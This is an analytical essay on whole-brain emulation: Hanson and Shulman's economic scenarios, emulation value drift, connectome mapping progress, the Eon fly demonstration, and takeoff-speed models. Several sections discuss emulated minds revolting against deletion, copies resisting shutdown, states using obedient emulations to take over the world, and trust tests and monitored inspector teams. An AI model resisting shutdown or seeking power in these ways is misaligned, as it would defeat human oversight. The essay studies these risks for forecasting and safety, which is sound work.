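Much of what these scenarios describe is bleak. In Hanson's model, as Shulman explains it, owners keep making copies for as long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent. Suppose a copy earns $30 an hour on hardware that costs $5 an hour. Each new copy makes a profit, but it also pushes wages down and hardware prices up, until an emulation earns only just enough to cover its running costs. Few humans could live on that wage, because they need food and housing.

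Hanson expected humans to live on what they owned instead. If returns on capital kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year, but someone with no savings would gain nothing. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online guide to one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book describes a similar prospect, in which humans might lead poor and meagre lives in a world of many competing AIs. The AIs might live much like slaves, perhaps because their makers had selected minds that liked living that way.

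### Millions of Alices

Shulman doubted that humans could even keep their property. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", posted the day after *Emulations Go Foom*, he asked what would happen to emulated programmers who lose their work to copies trained in a newer language. In his example, a Google server farm holds millions of copies of one programmer, Alice. The copies can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google prepares to switch them off.

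Shulman called this the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions, and asked whether they would go quietly. Most other emulations would expect the same fate before long, so the Alices could easily find allies. Emulations would also far outnumber humans, and some might serve in the army. Shulman had pointed out under Hanson's post that most genocides of the past century involved robbing and murdering a prosperous minority, and human owners would be such a minority. Even a peaceful decision to share the wealth could be disastrous for humans. If the world's output were divided equally among a trillion emulations and 8 billion humans, the humans would together get less than 1% of it, and a human costs far more to keep alive than an emulation.

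Shulman argued that humans would keep their wealth only if emulations were obedient enough to let their owners delete whole families of copies. But a government that could make emulations that obedient could also use them to take over the world.

Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that owners would not need such obedience. He argued that ordinary people in many poor societies had accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of unproductive old people, and that the vast majority of those societies were not totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could install devices that disable an emulation's body when its loan runs out, bring in replacements slowly so that rebels could not agree on when to act, or train each family of copies for several jobs. They could also let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and shut it off.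 They might also have to promise retirement in a cheap, slow virtual reality.

Retirement is the most promising of these, since an Alice who loses her job but stays alive has much less reason to fight. But Hanson expected societies that could avoid making such promises to have a competitive advantage, so competition would work against it. He has a fair answer to the claim that his scenario requires fanatical obedience, though it offers little comfort to the Alices.

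### Who finds this grim?

A bleak forecast is evidence against wishful thinking only if the forecaster also finds it bleak. Hanson said he was making no ethical claims, but he defended the outcome when Shulman pressed him. He said that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life, and that anyone alive today who could save some capital would benefit enormously from unrestrained growth in emulations. Shulman objected that people who don't exist yet cannot take part in a bargain, and that largely selfish humans would probably agree among themselves to avoid Hanson's favoured scenario.

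Two days after his reply about cheap life, Hanson described a bias that would make people pessimistic about the future. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", he cited psychological research finding that people think about distant things more abstractly. He inferred that they tend to imagine the future as a global conflict with a united and alien enemy, and to overlook the prospect of trillions of quirky future creatures, not fundamentally different from us, who mostly get along and enjoy simple daily pleasures. He added that a bias towards seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way". The same caveat applies to the bias that Tyler suspected in him.

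Someone with Hanson's values could look forward to a world of poor, busy emulations, so the low wages and short lives are weaker evidence against wishful thinking in his case than they would be for someone horrified by them. But if the vast new population attracted him, his motive was not the one Tyler named, unless Tyler counted emulations as part of the human race.

### Copies that would die for one another

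Shulman's later paper on self-sacrificing groups of emulations is harder to read as comforting. Shulman describes an owner who saves an emulation when it is most alert, then starts a copy from that saved state for each short task and deletes the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for any job that takes less than about an hour. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist deletion, but at subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would let the willing copies outbid everyone else for hardware. Most of the population would then belong to such groups, which Shulman called "superorganisms".

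Owners might find suitable people quickly. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Someone who believes a copy preserves what matters might regard deletion, followed by a restart from last night's saved state, as no worse than forgetting an evening. But the survey asked only about a copy that replaces the person, not about dying for a copy that is already running.

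Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its lost members by running new copies on captured hardware.

In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller feared the period before emulations became cheap. He thought the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down and make sure emulations were friendly. But each would gain by taking huge risks whatever the other did, so both would take them. Hanson answered that there need not be a race to win.

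Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap for emulation, described dystopias in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). One of them, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins when some people upload themselves. Shulman summarises the danger as competition among emulations that removes most happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

### Would emulations stay human?

Yudkowsky doubted that emulations would stay sane. Commenting under *Emulations Go Foom*, he compared them to clever people who seem nice at first and end up "slowly going insane in the same way". Copies share their weaknesses, so they could break down at the same time. Among a thousand human employees who each have a 1% chance of breaking down, about ten breakdowns can be expected. With a thousand copies of one such person doing the same work, there may instead be a 1% chance that they all break down together.

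Attempts to make emulations more intelligent could also change what they want. An emulation might make many copies of itself with small random alterations, test them, keep the cleverest and repeat the process. Nobody understands the brain well enough to select for intelligence alone, so each round could also alter the copies' values. The people involved might not be cautious. A scan that destroys the brain would attract volunteers who are unusually willing to take risks, and anyone who continued the experiments would have to tolerate creating many psychologically damaged copies. Long pauses between rounds would give the improved copies time to find a safer method, but rivals who skipped the pauses would advance faster.

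It is uncertain whether this could work at all. According to one reader, Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that brains are too fragile for random changes to achieve much. The reader replied that people can still function after surgeons remove half of their brain. But the fact that brains can tolerate damage gives no reason to expect that random changes would produce a genius.

Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing order or the human population, but, as his title suggests, he did not take this for granted.

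### The case for hope

The hopeful argument is that an emulation starts out with human values. Developers of engineered AI have to put acceptable values into a system that has none, and may be unable to tell whether they succeeded, whereas developers of emulations can choose someone whose character they already know. They can put thousands of copies through staged temptations, watch the software as the copies respond, and repeatedly restore the ones they trust from a saved state.

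Shulman thought rival states could use such copies to enforce a treaty against dangerous technology. Each state would contribute copies of its trusted emulations to joint inspection teams. Every member could check that nobody had tampered with the team's software, and could raise the alarm independently. The members would send only short, public messages, so that they couldn't pass on secrets in code. After an inspection, the team would return to its saved state and forget whatever else it had seen. A government could therefore give these inspectors much more access than it would ever give a human spy.

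Shulman wrote that a state with one copy of a loyal emulation for every resident could use the copies to uphold a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny. He concluded that superorganisms would increase the danger of a single power with bad values but reduce the danger of unrestrained competition. He also concluded that people should try to shape the character of the first emulations.

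The tests also raise an ethical problem, because they involve deceiving and deleting minds that may be people. Yudkowsky called Hanson's plan to cut corners on a working emulation completely unethical. Hanson did not think it was obviously wrong to experiment on a willing volunteer or on oneself. But consent given before a scan may not be enough, because the copies who undergo the tests might change their minds.

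Trustworthy emulations would still have to deal with engineered AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) is from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which gives priority to preventing suffering. The paper warns that fast emulations would also speed up work on other kinds of AI, so even if the emulations were safe, the other AI would still have to be made safe. However, humans could leave that work to the emulations.

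How much brain emulation helps with AI safety depends on who gets the extra speed, since an emulated engineer building a dangerous AI could think as fast as an emulated safety researcher. Emulation gives safety researchers more time only if cautious people control it, or if fast minds are better at monitoring engineered AI than at building it.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, combined estimates from participants in a 2011 workshop at the Singularity Summit gave a 14% chance of a good outcome if emulation or brain-inspired AI came first, and the same chance if AI with a more mathematical design did. The first estimate covers two technologies, so it doesn't show what participants thought of emulation alone, but it gives little support to the idea that people who took emulation seriously expected it to save everyone.

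More recently, the hope has become less a prediction and more a plan for saving humanity. Schons began his research partly for this reason. Even some people who oppose emulation research agree that a faithful emulation would be an AI with mostly human values. They think one or more emulated people might have a good chance of ending the danger from engineered AI, and that this would probably be worth the risk of creating minds so powerful and so cut off from other people. Someone can support this plan while thinking it unlikely to succeed, just as a patient can try a treatment that usually fails.

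### The danger of a half-finished emulation

Those opponents object to what would happen along the way. Before researchers can emulate a complete person, they will produce good models of single neurons, of the rules by which neurons learn, and of small pieces of cortex. AI developers could use any of these, or train their own systems to imitate recordings of brain activity. A project that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem might therefore speed up engineered AI without producing the human mind that was supposed to control it.

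Some developers are already interested. Critics point to Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding. A neuroscientist there has spoken of collecting brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that emulation would greatly speed up brain-inspired AI, because emulation is mostly "copying without insight". AI developers often learn more from cognitive psychology, which describes what mental systems do, than from the details of cells. Emulation projects might also draw money and scientists away from engineered AI, or alarm its developers into moving faster. The group finds the overall effect unclear.

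Critics reply that nobody could complete an emulation by copying alone. A project would need to simplify its models, test them on small pieces of brain and fill in missing measurements, and researchers would learn something about how the brain works from each of these steps.

Machine learning could fill some of the gaps, but this would weaken the case for safety. Developers would train the missing parts to work well, which doesn't require them to work as a human brain does. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge as it learned in inhuman ways. Leaving out the slower processes of learning would keep them from AI developers, but the emulation could not form lasting memories or new concepts. Critics think it would then be about as useful as existing language models.

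A project might keep its partial results from AI developers, but it would have to keep them secret for many years while staff came and went, and even the news that a method worked would help others. If another laboratory had already discovered the brain's important algorithms, an emulation project would have less to give away, and critics accept that the research could then be worthwhile.

Whether the plan makes sense depends on the size of these effects. Suppose that engineered AI brings a 20% risk of catastrophe, that a finished emulation would reduce this to 10%, and that an unfinished project would raise it to 21%. The project then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of finishing in time is better than 1 in 11. If an unfinished project would raise the risk to 25%, the chance must be better than 1 in 3. Rapid progress in engineered AI makes partial brain models less valuable to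 its developers, which reduces the harm from an unfinished project, but it also leaves less time to finish.

### Hoping for emulation while fearing it

People can make a bleak forecast and still be wishful about which technology will come first. Someone who gives humanity a 30% chance if emulation wins and a 10% chance if engineered AI wins has good reason to hope for emulation and to fear both. Tyler was wrong if he meant that the scenario itself was a happy one, because its details are grim. But people may still exaggerate the chance of emulation because the alternative frightens them more.

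Shulman is a poor example of wishful thinking. He feared a race between states, and he worked out in detail how trustworthy emulations might prevent one. Yet in a later online discussion of his superorganism paper, he said he thought emulation probably would not come first.

Even someone who accepts the darkest of these forecasts could still hope, more modestly, that something recognisably human will continue. One participant in an online discussion argued that if an upload killed everyone else, at least one human would survive, and any change in its values would be a natural evolution of human values. Another replied that the upload might alter itself until it was hardly human. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a gentler kind of continuity. He thinks that to match the speed and capacity of machines, people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either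 by replacing their brains gradually or by scanning and then enhancing them.

This wish is hard to detect from someone's predictions, because almost every emulation scenario satisfies it to some extent. Hanson's poor workers and the Alices are all recognisably human. Only something like Bostrom's mindless future would clearly fail to satisfy it.

An experiment could test for wishful thinking more directly. Researchers could give two groups of readers the same technical evidence about scanning, computing and progress in AI, but tell one group that emulations are likely to keep human values and the other that they are likely to lose them. Both groups would estimate the chance that emulation comes first. Whether emulations keep their values has little bearing on how soon anyone can scan a brain, so higher estimates from the first group would suggest wishful thinking. Both groups would have to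 assume the same level of funding, since investors might pay more for emulations they expected to trust.

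## Which comes first, and what emulation tells us about timing

Forecasters could learn something about machine intelligence from the prospect of brain emulation, even if nobody ever completes an emulation. In 2008 a commenter gave Tyler this as the first of seven reasons to take the subject seriously, arguing that if emulation is likely by some date, business as usual is unlikely to last much beyond it. Tyler replied that "the bound is too big", meaning that the date was too late to add much to what he already knew.

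### A limit on how late machine intelligence can be

A working emulation of a human brain would be a machine with human-level intelligence. The chance of getting such a machine by some date, by any route, therefore can't be lower than the chance of getting it through emulation. If E means that emulation arrives by the date and A means that engineered AI of human ability does, then

P(E or A) ≥ P(E)

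Someone who gives emulation a 50% chance by 2100 must give human-level machine intelligence at least the same chance, since emulation is one route to it. If they had given all the routes together 10%, they have to raise that figure to at least 50% or lower their estimate for emulation. An estimate of 80% for all the routes is already above the minimum, so it doesn't need to change.

Tyler was in the second position. Most of the brain researchers in Hanson's informal survey thought emulation feasible within a century, which puts the limit at about 2108. That date might surprise someone who expected no machine intelligence for several hundred years, but Tyler expected engineered minds much sooner. His answer was reasonable given his forecast, but it gave people with later forecasts no reason to ignore the argument.

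If the 50% is emulation's chance of arriving by 2100 without engineered AI, the bound holds even if Tyler is right about the order and people might abandon emulation once they had engineered AI. Suppose engineered AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100. The chance that at least one of the two arrives is then 10% plus half of the remaining 90%, or 55%. If engineered AI has a 60% chance, the total is 80%. The total never falls below 50%, so someone can accept Tyler's whole prediction and still use emulation as a backstop. Because the bound holds whichever comes first, it doesn't support the claim that emulation will come first.

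It is less certain that human-level machines would end business as usual, since the first emulations may be too slow and expensive to change much. If an emulation built by 2100 had a 60% chance of being cheap enough by then to transform the economy, the limit would drop from 50% to 30%.

### Borrowing from the brain

The commenter's second reason was that a path to emulation is also a path to AI that borrows from the brain. Tyler had no need to dispute this. It helps his case, because a machine that uses the brain's learning rules without copying anyone's brain is engineered AI.

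Developers of brain-inspired AI wouldn't have to wait for a map of a whole brain. If researchers discovered the brain's rules by 2060 and finished a human emulation by 2090, brain-inspired AI could arrive up to 30 years before the emulation. But this earlier date is much less certain than the timing bound. An emulation has human-level intelligence by definition, while nobody knows whether the brain's rules would produce a capable mind without the wiring added by evolution and a lifetime of learning.

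Developers can also borrow from the brain without mapping it. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) compares the repeated wiring behind a fly's compound eye to a convolutional neural network, a type of AI that recognises images. Engineers built these networks long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain, drawing partly on what physiologists had learned by recording single neurons in cats.

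AI currently seems to help brain mapping more than brain mapping helps AI. Sebastian Seung, who co-led the first map of a whole adult fly brain, said in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that his team could not have reconstructed the wiring by hand. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Forecasts for the two technologies are therefore linked. Better AI brings emulation closer, and a stall in AI would slow emulation somewhat.

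### How much of a brain researchers can map and record

The FlyWire Consortium published that first map, or connectome, in October 2024. It covered only the brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, told the news site The Transmitter that such maps were "kind of a brain in a vat". She has since co-written *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), which describes a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026 another team published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

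Researchers also need recordings of living neurons. In the fly and the worm, these recordings lag behind the maps. The table draws on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and on Schons's essay for Asimov Press.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress in mapping the wiring | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete in about ten animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete in a few animals | Tens of thousands |
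| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples from patients |

Even these recordings are short and often too slow to catch individual signals. The best methods for mice record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording the whole mouse brain would require measuring 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times as many measurements. The brain also has to stay alive and healthy during the recording, whereas researchers can store a dead brain for years before imaging it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore predicts that recording whole mammal brains will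 remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is essentially a large table. Each entry, A_ij, gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus or minus sign to show whether they excite or inhibit neuron i. As Mineault explains, the table doesn't give the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives or the electrical properties of the receiving neuron.

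These omissions can change what a circuit does. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and another neuron contacts it through five synapses. If each synapse adds 1 millivolt, the neuron doesn't fire, but if each adds 3 millivolts, it does. The entry in the table is 5 in both cases. Timing also matters, because signals that arrive too far apart fade before they add up.

Electron microscopes reveal a cell's shape but very little of its chemistry, so researchers can't get most of the missing numbers from the images. A map of one moment also can't show how the connections will change as the animal learns. Researchers hope to learn from flies and fish how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then to apply this to mammal brains, which they can't fully record. Schons's forecasts for mice and humans depend on this approach, which he calls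 speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

Yet models with very little detail have worked better than one might expect from this list of omissions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in which every neuron had the same properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and the results agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model couldn't learn, court or fly.

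This success is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information in a fly, but weaker evidence that it does in people. Mineault points out that brains vary little from fly to fly and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. People probably store what they learn partly in the strengths of synapses, which a count of synapses omits.

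### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating pieces of banana, beside a flickering image of its brain. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who claimed the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

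Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team joined Shiu's brain model to a virtual body that other researchers had built. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. When the body touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates how the activity spreads. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The program reads only a handful of these in the model, and their activity determines whether the body turns, walks, grooms or eats. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

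Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. They also included a model of the fly's visual system, but called its activity "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

Critics objected that viewers would credit the brain model with work the body model had done. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The online essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

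Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested a related concern. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, her team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated worm brain could then make the fly walk. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, said a random network connected to the body might also make it walk.

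Brunton's experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain. It casts less doubt on the grooming and feeding, because Eon used neurons that experiments had already linked to those behaviours, and Shiu's model had produced the right activity in those neurons before it was connected to a body. A better test would be to scramble the model's connections, leave everything else unchanged and see whether a dusty fly still stopped to groom. Eon's account describes no such test. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

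The map of the male fly inspired more demonstrations in September, including flies that seemed to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Because the map includes the nerve cord, it should eventually let researchers replace some of the ready-made controllers that Eon used. But Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

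### From a map of a mouse to an emulated human

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, but nobody has a map of a whole mouse brain. The largest detailed reconstruction, published in April 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with 523 million synapses and about 120,000 neurons, less than one in 500 of a mouse's total. Princeton University (2025) describes models built from the project's data as a "digital twin" of the mouse brain, on which scientists can try out hypotheses before running laboratory tests. An American government project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

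In 2023 the research charity Wellcome published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping all of it. The plan recommends a 10–15 year timeline and estimates that correcting the software's tracing errors by hand would take about 100,000 person-years. Schons reports the plan's cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for this proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. The proofreading estimate works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year, so most of it is labour, and software that made fewer errors would remove most of the cost.

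E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that is developing its own way to reduce proofreading, estimates that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost. But its breakdown also allows $300 million for imaging and $800 million for alignment and tracing, which would make the share lower, between 86% and 95%.

Schons now claims that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He cites three advances. The first swells brain tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. The second, E11 Bio's method, gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, making it easier to trace. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google program that rejects traced neurons with implausible shapes and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

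PATHFINDER alone would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate to between about $90 million and $260 million. That would leave little or nothing of Schons's budget for imaging, so his figure also requires large savings from the other two methods. Later in the same essay he expects the first mouse map to cost in the "low hundreds of millions", which is easier to reconcile with these numbers, and further ones to cost tens of millions each. The starting point is also uncertain, since Schons puts the current price of proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain, several times Wellcome's estimate. The cost has probably fallen a great deal, but nobody will know by how much until someone maps a whole mouse brain.

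A map is only one part of an emulation. Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly into the 2090s. Extrapolating roughly from current prices, he puts the first human map alone at about $100 billion, so his forecast for a human emulation assumes that mapping will get cheaper.

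The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, similarly describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". This isn't independent confirmation, because the institute was discussing the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Schons led and an institute scientist co-wrote.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. That is enough for the timing bound, since a generic human mind would still have human-level intelligence. But Hanson and Shulman imagined copying people who already had valuable skills. A generic emulation might have to learn a profession first, and Shulman's project couldn't fill its computers with copies of its best engineers.

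An emulation would also be expensive to run. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with even simple neuron models would take about 20,000 of the graphics chips used to run AI. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $40,000 an hour. In the closest attempt so far, a team at Fudan University in 2024 simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed. The team had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells. By Hanson's own test, an emulation at these prices would have little direct commercial value, so the end of business as usual would have to wait until costs fell further.

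### Engineered AI by comparison

No one has yet produced a complete working emulation of an animal, while engineered AI already does many human tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 250 times as long.

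METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. But a model that fails half the time needs close supervision. The tasks also come mainly from software and related fields and have results that METR can check, so a long horizon on them doesn't mean that a model could manage an office for two days.

Another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that the model scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information stays available to the model. The score therefore depends heavily on the surrounding software, and the foundation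 doesn't claim that the model has general human intelligence.

Engineered AI also earns money before it is finished, as Tyler expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Revenue doesn't prove that AI can replace whole employees, though. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier.

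These measurements strongly support Tyler's prediction about the order, though they don't show that any system can do everything a person can. Emulation hasn't yet produced a worker of any kind. Tyler's comparison with aircraft also looks stronger than it did in 2008, since developers reached this point without copying anyone's brain.

Forecasts leave emulation a narrow chance of coming first. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, at least 13 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects general AI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as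 the median date if it does arrive.

That is close to Schons's date, but the two forecasts describe different achievements. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An emulation of an ordinary person would fall far short of that standard, so AI that only matched an ordinary person should arrive before the panel's date. For emulation to come first, engineered AI would have to stay well short of human ability for two decades or more while emulation kept to an optimistic schedule. Schons doubts that AI can greatly speed up that schedule, because much of the work is slow and physical, such as preparing and imaging tissue.

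### Who still needs the bound

The timing bound has tightened since 2008, when Hanson's informal survey suggested emulation would take about a century. Schons's range runs from the late 2040s to the 2090s. But expectations for engineered AI have moved too. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%). Emulation would have to be more than 40% likely by then to raise that estimate, and Schons's wide margin for delay makes a figure that high hard to defend. For 2100, a 50% chance of emulation adds nothing to the panel's 80%. Tyler's complaint that the limit is too loose now applies to most people who follow AI closely.

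The bound still matters to someone who gives human-level machine intelligence only a 10% chance by 2100 because they think present AI methods will stall. Whatever stalls those methods needn't stop emulation, so this person also has to explain why nobody will emulate a brain in the next 74 years. The cost of mapping is a weaker explanation than it was in 2023. A better one is that researchers may not be able to work out from a dead brain how its neurons behaved, or how they would have gone on learning.

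## How fast could a takeoff go?

The commenter's fifth reason to Tyler for taking emulation seriously was that results about an emulation takeoff suggest what to look for with engineered AI. Tyler replied that people could think about this more clearly without emulations. He may be right, but the commenter's point doesn't depend on emulation arriving first, or on anyone wanting it to. Shulman's reasoning about copied researchers, if sound, applies to any researcher that runs as software. A critic who dismisses the emulation scenario as wishful thinking still has to say how fast a takeoff by other means could go.

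Engineered AI could be copied and sped up as emulations could, since a trained AI is also a file. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Shulman expected a workforce of that size from emulations.

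People know roughly what an emulation of a good engineer could do, because it would start from human abilities. Engineered AI doesn't have that starting point, and its abilities are uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. A million copies of the same system would all have the same weaknesses.

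Engineered AI should also be easier to improve than a copied brain, as Chalmers argued. Today's AI systems are hard to understand because they consist largely of numbers set by training. But developers wrote the training program and can change it and train again, although a training run can take three months or more.

### More researchers or faster ones

A speed bound is a floor or a ceiling on how fast a takeoff can go once it has begun. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argues for a floor. A project that can copy competent researchers and run them faster has more research effort, which should produce some extra progress even if no one becomes more intelligent. Chan and colleagues support this by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

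Having fewer researchers is not the same as having slower ones, however. People who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. Economists represent these losses by raising the number of researchers, N, to a power λ that is at most 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the name "stepping-on-toes effect". A team that thinks s times as fast does s times as much in a year, as long as it doesn't have to wait for anything outside. Its yearly output, measured in years of work by one ordinary researcher, is

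N^λ × s

The table shows how long two teams would take to add 10,000 researcher-years of progress. Both teams use the same amount of computing power, assuming that the amount an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed.

| Value of λ | A million emulations at human speed | A thousand emulations at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no losses) | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |
| 0.7 | 230 days | 29 days |
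| 0.5 (square root of headcount) | 10 years | 115 days |

If λ is 0.5, a million emulations at human speed do only as much as a thousand researchers who never get in each other's way, so Shulman's floor is much lower than it first appears. Anders Sandberg thought such losses were serious. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), he wrote that 10,000 people researching for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. But a thousand emulations at ten times human speed could do those ten years of thinking in one.

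The choice between copies and speed can also decide whether progress accelerates. Ord discusses an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, λ is the exponent on L, and δ is the researchers' productivity. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Suppose A is the efficiency of the software. If a project uses every gain to run more copies, L rises in proportion to A, the rate of improvement scales as A^(1+λ−β), and the growth rate of A rises if λ is greater than β. If the project keeps the same number of researchers and uses the gains to speed them up, the rate of improvement scales as A^(2−β), and the growth rate rises if β is below 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, the exponent is 0.8 for copying and 1.3 for speed, so the growth rate falls over time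 in the first case and rises in the second.

Nobody knows λ for a team of emulations. Copies of one engineer might coordinate more easily than strangers, but they would tend to have the same ideas.

### What would have to wait

Computing power is the most immediate limit. Schons estimates that emulating one human brain would take 20,000 chips, which would need about 20 megawatts if each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling. A million emulations would need 20 terawatts, more than five times the world's average electricity output. If emulations were a thousand times as efficient, a million of them would still need 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. So most of the efficiency gains Hanson expected would have to come before a project could assemble Shulman's workforce, while its researchers were still mostly human.

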